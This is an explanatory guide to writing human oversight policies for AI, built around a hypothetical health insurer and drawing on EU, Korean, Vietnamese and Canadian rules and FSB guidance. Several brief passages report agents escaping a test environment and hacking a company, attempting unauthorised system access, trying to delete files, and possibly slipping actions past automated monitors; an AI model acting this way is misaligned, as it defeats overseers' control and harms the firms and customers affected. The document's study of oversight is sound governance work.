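# Writing a human oversight policy for AI: scope, risk levels, depth of review and the ban on rubber-stamping

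## What a human oversight policy is and what the law already requires

A human oversight policy is an organisation's binding rule on when and how people must check, approve, override or stop its AI systems. Organisations write one when they let AI systems draft documents, recommend decisions about people or take actions in other software, and want somebody to be accountable for the results. The policy normally applies to a workflow, the sequence of steps by people and AI systems that leads to a decision or an action. The workflow often matters more than the model, because a language model that summarises meeting notes can also summarise a patient's file for a doctor who is about to choose a treatment. The reviewer is the person whose job is to judge an AI output or a proposed action, before or after it takes effect.

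Many companies already have documents that resemble a human oversight policy. An AI principles statement lists values, such as fairness or accountability, but doesn't specify who must do what. An acceptable-use policy limits how employees may use AI tools, such as which customer data they may paste in, but does little to govern what happens to the output. An operating manual covers a single system, including how to stop it. An oversight policy applies across systems and specifies who may stop a system and when they must do so. Without one, even a company with the other three documents may have no rule on whether someone must read a rejection letter before it is sent.

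### One insurer, three systems

A hypothetical health insurer runs three AI systems. Its staff use a drafting assistant to write internal memos. A claims system recommends whether to approve or deny 1,200 health claims a day. It recommends denial for 240 of them, and the insurer has 10 reviewers to check its work. A coding agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step programming tasks by itself, proposes changes to the payment software.

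A bad memo wastes a colleague's afternoon, but a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, and a faulty change to the payment software can misdirect thousands of transfers before anybody notices. Reviewers' time is also limited. If the 10 reviewers looked at every claim, each would have 120 a day, or four minutes per claim in an eight-hour day without breaks. If they looked only at denials, each would have 24 a day, or 20 minutes per claim, but nobody would see the wrongful approvals.

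Whoever drafts this insurer's policy has seven questions to settle:

- Which workflows does the policy cover? The drafting assistant could fall outside it, or inside it with almost no duties attached.
- How risky is each workflow? The answer puts it in a risk level, a class based on the harm it could do.
- How deep does review go? Review depth runs from logging only to two people deciding independently.
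- Who reviews? A denial may need a nurse or a doctor, and a change to the payment software needs an engineer.
- Who may override the system in one case, and who may stop it altogether?
- What must reviewers record?
- Who audits the records, and how often?

A gap in any of these will eventually cause problems. Suppose the policy lets reviewers override decisions but lets nobody stop the system. If the claims system starts denying every physiotherapy claim, reviewers can only reverse the denials one at a time while new ones keep arriving.

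### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy writers often use one of three labels to describe the depth of review. A human in the loop must act before an output takes effect. For example, when the claims system recommends a denial, no letter goes out until a reviewer approves it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. For example, an engineer follows the alerts while the coding agent tries out its changes in a test environment, and can halt it. A human in command decides whether, where and for what purpose the organisation uses a system. The insurer's head of claims is in command when she rules that the claims system may not handle experimental cancer drugs, or withdraws it after a month of poor results.

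These labels specify a person's position in the workflow but not what the person does there. Two reviewers can both be in the loop when one opens the medical file, reads the doctor's note and compares it with the terms of cover, and the other clicks "approve" after four seconds. The engineer on the loop may get three alerts a week or nine hundred. One system can also have people in all three positions, with a reviewer on the denials, a supervisor watching the automatic approvals and an executive in charge of the whole system.

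A clause such as "a human in the loop shall oversee all claims decisions" commits an insurer to very little. A more useful clause names an act that an auditor can check, such as "Before a denial goes out, a reviewer opens the claimant's medical file and writes down the reason for the denial."

### The EU AI Act: Articles 14 and 26

The EU AI Act divides oversight duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If the insurer buys its claims system, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer, but if it builds the system itself, it is both. The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines through lists of uses and products.

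Article 14 is addressed to the provider. Under the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider builds some of them into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Together they must enable the people on duty, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

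- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

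Most of this concerns what people are able to do. A vendor can satisfy the fourth item by making an override possible, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how often or how carefully anyone considers using it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that matches faces against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

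The deployer's duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system in operation and keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes or helps make decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so the insurer would need to check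 whether it counts as one.

Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Much of an oversight policy consists of decisions that fall within this freedom. Neither article sets how many minutes a reviewer gets per claim, what share of wrong denials reviewers must catch, or what the insurer does on a day when 10 reviewers face 400 denials instead of 240. "Authority" could mean that a reviewer may reverse a denial alone or may only ask a manager to do so.

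Some deployers do not even make these choices. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". It also describes teams that have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but no approved document giving the reasons. The insurer would need such a document for its claims system. Whether a private insurer's claims tool is high-risk depends on the exact wording of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on what the tool does in practice.

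The insurer has time to prepare because these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The postponement did not change the wording of Article 14, so an organisation can already draft a policy based on it. European data protection law already applies, and it has its own test of whether human involvement in an automated decision is meaningful.

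### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. As DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains, Article 34 requires human oversight for "high-impact" AI, but the Act contains no general duty of oversight. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists among the high-impact areas health care services and judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments.

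Under guidelines from South Korea's science ministry, the classification of an AI system depends partly on the quality of human oversight. According to Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system in a listed area generally stays out of the high-impact category if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. If the review is largely a rubber stamp, the system is more likely to be classified as high-impact. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to show that their reviews are substantive. Under the EU's Article 14, by contrast, the duty to provide for oversight follows from the classification. The South Korean guidelines are not legally binding, and oversight is only one of several factors and plays no part in some sectors.

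For high-impact systems, Eichen contrasts the Korean rules with the EU AI Act, which puts most of the burden on the provider. Korea splits the duties between the developer and the business that uses the AI, according to which stage of the system's life each controls. Developers design the criteria for human intervention and the emergency stop, and businesses that use the AI to serve customers must be able to pause, restart or disable it. Those businesses may adopt a developer's existing measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but they remain responsible for human oversight and documentation themselves. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing, reports a grace period of at least one year during which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Fines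 are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000.

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, is broader in principle. Article 4 of LuatVietnam's English text, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), calls for humans to be able to control and intervene in all decisions and behaviours of AI systems, whatever their risk. Article 7 prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human supervision mechanisms the law prescribes. On a plain reading, "falsifying" could cover a log of reviews that nobody carried out. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design for human supervision and deployers to keep intervention possible during use.

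The liability rule in Article 29 may concern a deployer more than any of this. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the injured person even if it managed and used the system according to the rules, with narrow exceptions. It can then recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. Documenting compliance would therefore not protect a Vietnamese insurer from such a claim, but an oversight policy that catches wrong denials would reduce the number of such claims. Systems already running when the law took effect have 18 months to comply in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months in other fields.

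### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could supply some of the detail these laws leave out. Two standards on human oversight are still drafts, according to the standards bodies' most recent listings.

The European one, prEN 18229-3, comes from CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write standards in support of the AI Act. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the German edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the German public could comment until 7 October. The table of contents DIN published groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, which describe the work more clearly than "in the loop" does. Other headings cover reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Overload is the insurer's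 problem on a day with 400 denials. But the insurer is not the main audience, because the British listing, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, says the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

The draft could become a published standard quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI Act standards may skip the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. Publication alone brings no legal benefit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks a standard against the Act, and that only a reference in the EU's Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows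 the standard is legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, suits the insurer better. ISO/IEC (2025) issued it for comment in November 2025, with a deadline of 16 February 2026, and describes it as guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems for all types of organisations. Because it is guidance, it will impose no requirements of its own.

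Organisations can already buy ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for managing AI, which ISO/IEC (2026) list as a current European standard since 18 March 2026. It covers the management system into which an oversight policy would fit. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, deals specifically with Article 14.

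## Three views of what the policy should demand

The laws and draft standards leave the insurer to decide how much review is enough, and the advice on that question conflicts. Many regulators want people to review AI outputs, and to do so more closely as the risk rises. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, would count review as a safeguard only where evidence shows that it works. Developers of AI agents and some financial supervisors doubt that people can usefully approve every step a fast system takes. They would require human approval for only a few steps, monitor the rest automatically and make a named person answer for the results.

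### Closer review as risk rises

Mistakes are often much easier to correct before an AI output takes effect than afterwards. A reviewer at the insurer can stop a wrongful denial in 20 minutes by reading the medical file. If the denial letter goes out, the patient may put off an operation or borrow money to pay for it, and the insurer may learn of the error only if the patient appeals. Reviewers can also use information that never reached the system, such as a phone call from the patient's surgeon that morning. Because their time is limited, it makes sense to spend most of it where an error would do the most harm.

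The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, has set out this position in some detail. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 10 June 2026, recommends 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under Sound Practice 10, firms should fit human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy and complexity of each use of AI, and to how well staff can explain the results.

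The FSB also says that people need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene for oversight to be meaningful. It suggests that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, track when reviewers override the system, and assess whether they oversee it effectively. Firms then choose one or more forms of oversight, and the FSB lists six common ones.

| Form | What people do | The FSB's example |
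|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI tools help them monitor performance | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits | Governing highly autonomous systems, such as AI agents |
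| Kill switch | Halt the system, or return its work to people in stages | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | Reconsidering a loan denial that a customer thinks is biased |

Most firms would want several of these six forms for any system that matters, because one doesn't replace another. A patient may need to appeal a denial even if a reviewer approved it, and the insurer needs a way to halt the claims system however many reviewers it employs.

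The FSB uses health claims as its example of human-in-the-loop, which it considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. If the insurer took the definition literally, its 10 reviewers would have to check all 1,200 claims a day, at four minutes each. But the FSB also tells firms to consider feasibility and the efficient use of resources, so the insurer could reasonably decide to review every denial and only a sample of the approvals.

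The FSB suggested additional rules for AI agents. As Reuters reported when the draft came out, it warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. Firms would define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, including high-risk actions and any steps outside the agent's original scope. For payments, a firm could require one or two people to authorise any transaction above a certain value. It could also keep agents out of the payment system, so that a person has to execute each transfer.

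The draft also includes triggers for switching between forms of oversight when performance changes or users ask for it. At the insurer, a jump in successful appeals could move the claims system from sampled review to approval of every decision.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October, after a public consultation. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. In June, approval checkpoints were one item in a long list of possible controls on agents, so the FSB appears to be giving them more emphasis.

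The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An employee told to clear the claims backlog by Friday knows not to do it by denying every claim, but a firm that thinks of its agent as an employee may forget to rule that out for the agent.

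Recent incidents help explain the stricter position. Reuters mentions one from July, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an example from the FSB's report that is closer to the insurer's business. Tests at a large life insurance company showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Requiring approval for deletions would let a person refuse, provided the agent could not bypass the requirement.

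The FSB's practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risk exposure. They may still matter, because the law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence how supervisors work.

Critics object that a risk level determines how much review a firm requires, but does not show whether the review will catch mistakes. The insurer could put denials in its highest risk level, allow 20 minutes for each and still miss most of the wrongful ones if reviewers read the file looking for reasons to agree with the system. The problem may be worse for riskier decisions. A request for an experimental cancer drug, for example, is among the most dangerous claims to get wrong and among the hardest to judge.

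Supporters of risk-based review can answer that the FSB anticipated this problem. It tells firms to investigate rubber-stamping, which it describes as consistently approving an agent's recommendations without modification, and also the opposite pattern, in which people override an agent so often that the agent is probably at fault. This is only a partial answer, because the FSB set no pass mark for reviewers in the June draft, and Sound Practice 10 did not specify what a firm should do with a system whose reviewers perform badly.

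### Review counts only when evidence shows that it works

Green starts from that gap. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be able to override the algorithm or be meaningfully involved. Green argues that these policies have two serious flaws, and that the second follows from the first.

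The first is that people can't do what the policies require of them. An official who oversees an algorithm has to notice when its advice is wrong and replace it with something better. Green reviews research in which people often failed at both, following bad advice in some cases and rejecting good advice in others. If he is right, an official's power to override the algorithm gives the public little protection, because the official won't reliably use it in the right cases.

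Green thinks the requirement does harm as well as failing to help, because it makes a doubtful system easier to defend. A government agency might be unable to justify letting a flawed algorithm decide who receives a disability benefit. It will find it much easier to justify an algorithm that only advises a caseworker, even if the caseworker nearly always follows the advice and applicants get the same results. This reasoning can work in court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion. The score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to receive written warnings about its limits.

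Human oversight also changes who is blamed when something goes wrong. The agency can point to the caseworker who approved the decision, and the vendor can say it only gave advice. Yet the people who chose, bought and configured the algorithm had far more influence over how often it would be wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the caseworker's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The insurer's nurse, with 24 denials to review before the end of the day, would be in the same position.

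Green proposes moving the main control from the individual official to the institution and reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could proceed only if the justification was approved through democratic review.

A company can copy the first half of Green's approach more easily than the second half, democratic review. The closest equivalent in a company is the review board, the internal body that approves, changes or refuses proposed uses of AI. But the board's members work for the company that expects to profit from the system, and patients have no vote. An insurer that adopts Green's approach would need to compensate for that, perhaps by giving outsiders seats on the board or publishing the test results.

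Suppose that 24 of the insurer's 240 daily denials are wrong. If the reviewers' detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they catch, is 80%, about five wrongful denials reach patients each day. If it is 25%, 18 do. The sentence "a qualified reviewer approves every denial" is true in both cases, so a review board that sees only this sentence can't tell them apart.

AI agents may make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of agents wears down human oversight. The insurer's coding agent illustrates how this might happen. A claims reviewer compares one recommendation with a medical file that exists independently of the claims system, while the engineer who oversees the coding agent may face 40 connected changes, the agent's own summary, and results from tests the agent wrote. Every request for approval interrupts other work, and clicking "approve" is much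 faster than reconstructing what the agent did. Engineers who stop writing code may also get worse at spotting faults in it. The FSB counts such deskilling among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT.

All of this can happen to a careful engineer, so training may do little to prevent it. The insurer would also have to test the engineer and the agent together, using the screens and summaries the engineer sees at work. A good result from last spring might be of little use to it after the vendor changes how the agent presents its requests.

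The main weakness of this argument is that it understates how hard testing is. Suppose the insurer plants 50 cases it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, in the review queue and reviewers catch 40. The measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The planted cases will also resemble mistakes that somebody has already thought of, while the most damaging error may be new. If the policy gives review no credit until the proof is complete, a cautious company could wait for years, and a less cautious one could conclude that unproven review isn't worth paying for.

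Supporters of Green's approach can accept much of this. A rough test can still distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 25%. A company can also keep reviewers whose performance it hasn't yet tested, as long as it doesn't use their presence to justify a system that would be too dangerous without them.

A harder objection to answer is that people also made mistakes when they decided claims before the insurer had any AI. If weak reviewers keep the claims system out of use, patients go back to that process, which may be worse and which probably nobody has tested either. A fair test would therefore run the same cases through both the system with its reviewers and the process it would replace. Testing both makes the demand for evidence more reasonable, but also more expensive to meet.

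Review can also do more than catch errors. A patient who has lost cover for an operation may want a person to listen to her and explain the decision, even if it is correct. The FSB includes redress among the benefits of human oversight, and a detection rate doesn't measure it. An insurer could offer such conversations whatever its test results, but it shouldn't count them as a control on errors.

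### Few approvals, automated monitoring and a named person

Some agents ask for permission before they edit a file, run a command or open a website. If the insurer's coding agent made 500 such requests a day and an engineer spent one minute on each, the reviews would take more than eight hours, and a minute would be far too short for a complicated change to the payment software. People who favour few approvals think that requiring approval for everything mostly tires engineers, and that an engineer would do more good by spending those hours on the five requests that could cause serious damage.

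Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, support the point about tiredness. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company reports that users approve 93% of permission requests and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate is worrying only if users approved dangerous requests, and the rate can't show whether they did. If 93% of the requests were harmless, users who approved 93% of them might have been doing an excellent job. The rate does show that most interruptions ended with the agent doing what it had proposed, so much of the engineer's attention went to reviews that changed nothing.

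A second Anthropic publication, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for moments when they need to step in.

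That would support the case for fewer approvals. But the figures could also be explained by experienced users giving the agent harder tasks and having to interrupt it more because it goes wrong more often. Some interruptions may also have nothing to do with safety, since users stop an agent when it is slow or has misunderstood the task. And Anthropic sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in research that favours fewer interruptions.

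Reducing approvals safely depends on limiting what the agent can do without them. One method is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections an agent can reach. The agent works freely inside it and needs permission only to reach anything outside. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. A similar reduction at the insurer would cut 500 requests to 80, giving the engineer six minutes for each in the same working day.

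Another method is to have a second AI system judge the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to decide which actions may go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic tested it on a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The figure is useful because companies rarely know how often their own engineers miss such cases.

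Some financial supervisors have moved in a similar direction. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. In its draft three weeks later, the FSB accepted that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or carried out by AI, but added that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even then.

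The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treats the draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. This reading goes somewhat further than the FSB did. In the draft, the FSB allowed monitoring by AI and noted that firms may need more of it as they use AI in more places, but it also kept human approval for high-risk actions. In October, it asked for more human oversight of risky agents.

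Naming a senior manager as accountable has an advantage over requiring approval of every step, because she can redesign the agent, reduce its permissions or withdraw it from the payment software, while the engineer who clicks "approve" usually can't. She will also have a stronger reason to act if a failure will count against her personally. This also reduces the unfairness that Green and Elish describe, because responsibility falls on somebody with the power to prevent the harm.

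But accountability works through incentives, and it doesn't stop a particular transfer. If the coding agent introduces a fault that sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts overnight, having a named manager responsible won't recover the money. Automated monitoring may not help either, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent could share its blind spots, and a capable agent might find actions that the monitor doesn't recognise as harmful. It also matters who chooses the few actions that still need approval, since the team that wants the agent to work faster has an incentive to keep the list short.

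The usual reply is that a company shouldn't rely on any one of these measures. The insurer can deny the agent access to live payments, make most of its changes easy to reverse and require a person's approval for the rest. The monitor then has to catch only what gets past the other limits. This design is reasonable for software, where engineers can often undo a mistake by restoring the previous version.

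The case for requiring few approvals is strong where actions are numerous and reversible, but it suits the claims system much less well. The insurer has enough reviewers to spend 20 minutes on each denial, so it can't argue that human review is impossible at this scale. Most denials also aren't reversible, because overturning one later doesn't undo the effects of three months without treatment.

### Where the views part

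Supporters of all three views would probably agree that the insurer needs a way to stop its systems, a record of what they did and a way for patients to appeal. Hardly anyone proposes that people check every AI output with equal care or check none at all. The three views still differ on six parts of the policy.

The disagreement over how to set risk levels comes first, because the policy's other clauses depend on the result. Regulators who favour risk-based review look mainly at how much harm a system could do and how much autonomy it has. People who want fewer approvals put more weight on whether somebody can undo the action. Green's argument is a warning against using human review to justify a lower risk level without evidence that the review works. South Korea's guidelines come close to what he warns against, since substantive human review can help keep a system out of the high-impact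 category. Much depends on how closely the authorities check whether a review is substantive.

Experiments can help to show whether reviewers catch errors. Supporters of risk-based policies expect competent people with enough time and authority to catch a useful share. Green expects reviewers to fail unless somebody shows otherwise. Those who would limit approvals expect reviewers to do well on a few unusual cases and badly on the four-hundredth routine one. Each expectation could be right for a different task, so the insurer can't assume that a result for coding agents also holds for medical claims.

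Staff time limits how deeply the insurer can review each case. Its 10 reviewers have 4,800 minutes a day between them, which allows 20 minutes for each of the 240 denials. If two people independently review every denial, each reviewer has 10 minutes per case, or six on a day with 400 denials. A supporter of risk-based review might ask the insurer to hire more reviewers. Someone who favours few approvals would rather reduce the number of cases that need two people. Green's approach would require the insurer to find out whether two hurried reviews catch more errors than one careful review, which is far from obvious.

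The three groups also disagree about what would prove that review is real. The FSB suggests looking for suspicious patterns in what people approve and override. This is easy for the insurer, which already has the data, but an approval rate such as Anthropic's 93% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were bad. Measuring the share of bad requests that reviewers catch gives more direct evidence but takes more work. Where few actions need human approval, the company also has to test its automated monitor, because the monitor does most of the checking.

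The three views also differ on who should have power over the system. Risk-based policies give it to the reviewer, who must be able to reject an output without fear of the consequences. Green would give the decisive power to an institution that can refuse the system before any reviewer sees it. Supporters of few approvals rely on a senior manager and on the engineers who set the agent's permissions. The insurer could combine these arrangements, but it would still have to specify whose decision stands when a nurse wants to stop the claims system and the head of claims wants to keep it running.

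The three views disagree most about what to do after a failed test. Suppose the claims system is ready to launch and will save the insurer a great deal of money, but reviewers in a trial caught only a quarter of the wrongful denials. A company with an ordinary risk-based policy could retrain the reviewers, add a second reviewer and launch on schedule. Someone who prefers few approvals might narrow the system's job, for example by letting it approve simple claims but never recommend a denial. Under a policy based on Green's argument, the insurer couldn't launch the system as planned until the reviewers did better in a new test or the system was safe enough without them.

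## What the policy covers and how it sorts work into risk levels

The policy applies to workflows, so the insurer has one entry for writing memos and another for deciding claims, even if the same language model does both. Both entries would remain in place if the insurer changed models. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also treat risk as something that arises when an organisation uses a system for a particular decision.

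Canada's federal government follows this principle in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered if it contributes at any point in the process, even when an officer makes the final decision. The same model could be covered when it summarizes a client's information that an officer will use to judge eligibility, but not when it summarizes an unclassified news article for colleagues.

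The directive also covers software not usually called AI, such as a scoring formula, if it assists or replaces human judgment, so a department can't avoid the rules by relabelling its software. The directive doesn't cover systems that only apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

### What counts as a decision

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision broadly. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making updated in March, describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A claims team might use a narrower meaning and say that its system only produces scores and that people make the decisions. Under the ICO's definition, a lettings platform makes a decision when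 its software analyses a person's rental history and blocks a lease. A shop's payment system doesn't make one when it rejects a type of card, because a person chose the accepted cards in advance.

The ICO then asks whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Its examples include refusing credit, restricting access to medical care and denying insurance. A film recommendation usually doesn't have such an effect. The same kind of decision can be significant for some people and trivial for others, so a company that can't confidently tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everyone.

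UK law has a third condition, that its rules on automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. An oversight policy should use the first two conditions but not the third. If having a reviewer took a workflow out of scope, the policy would stop covering the insurer's claims system once someone started clicking "approve".

The ICO's definition covers only decisions about people, so the insurer's policy also has to cover actions that move money or change records or software. The coding agent, for example, makes no decision about anyone when it edits the payment software.

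### Five common gaps in scope

The first gap is a score that helps settle a later decision. The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, and said it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". An officer made each decision, but the tool had already influenced how much scrutiny the application would get. The Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear a challenge to it, according to *When Is a Decision Automated?*.

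In recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that people must be involved in decisions about every candidate, not only those with the highest scores, because otherwise the software alone rejects everyone below the cut-off. After speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, these employers often don't realise it.

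A policy can also miss purchased tools, because the buyer may assume the vendor has dealt with the risk. Canada's directive applies to systems that departments buy as well as those they build. A department that uses proprietary software must make sure the government keeps the right to access and test it. The insurer could ask for the same right in its contract, along with notice of new AI features. Without that notice, an ordinary software update could add a "suggested outcome" box to the claims screen, and nobody would classify its risk.

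Staff also use AI without being asked. A nurse who is behind on her 24 denials might paste a medical file into a public chatbot and ask for a summary. The claims workflow then includes a second AI system that the insurer hasn't tested, and the summary may leave out the sentence that would have changed her mind. If the insurer bans such tools, staff may hide their use. It would probably learn more by letting staff register a tool in a few minutes and having them stop using it for claims until someone has classified it.

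Agents that call other agents can take work outside the policy one step at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest, one organisation controls all the agents and can change or stop them. In the next, several organisations work under agreed rules, and in the last, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If the insurer's claims agent negotiates with a hospital's billing agent, the insurer can't retrain or stop the hospital's agent and can only control what its own agent may accept, disclose or promise.

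The last gap is drift in how people use a system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that teams may start to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions, even if the agent was designed only to support decisions. DLA Piper makes a similar point about workflows in which the screen shows a recommendation but the internal process treats it as the default decision. This can happen without any change to the software, for example if a claims manager starts asking reviewers to explain themselves only when they disagree with the system.

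The insurer could deal with most of these gaps in one scope clause:

> This policy covers every workflow in which an automated system assists or replaces human judgment, or takes an action. It applies to systems that the company built, bought or received in an update, to tools that staff adopted without approval, to agents that another agent calls, and to trials that affect real customers. It applies even if a person makes the final decision. It does not cover spam filters, or software that only applies a fixed rule that a person set. A "decision" includes any score, ranking, summary or recommendation that may influence how the company treats a person.

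This clause is wider than Canada's rule because it includes the drafting assistant. The insurer could leave memos out, but then nobody would be monitoring the assistant when a manager began using it to write dismissal letters. Including memos adds little work if the lowest risk level imposes almost no duties.

### Canada's four impact levels

A policy this broad has to separate low-risk work, such as memos, from high-risk work, such as denials. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), like the FSB, wants oversight to be proportionate to risk. Canada has one of the most detailed schemes for measuring that risk.

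The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels. Its 2023 text lets systems decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the next amendment, keeps this division and describes the human role more fully.

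| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact | Human involvement in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system may decide alone; people take part in quality assurance and can override it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | Same as Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, possibly ongoing | People have a defined part in the process, review outputs for accuracy and make the final decision |
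| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | Same as Level III |

The directive remains mandatory for federal institutions (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), although it does not cover some bodies, such as the Canada Revenue Agency. The government amended it on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

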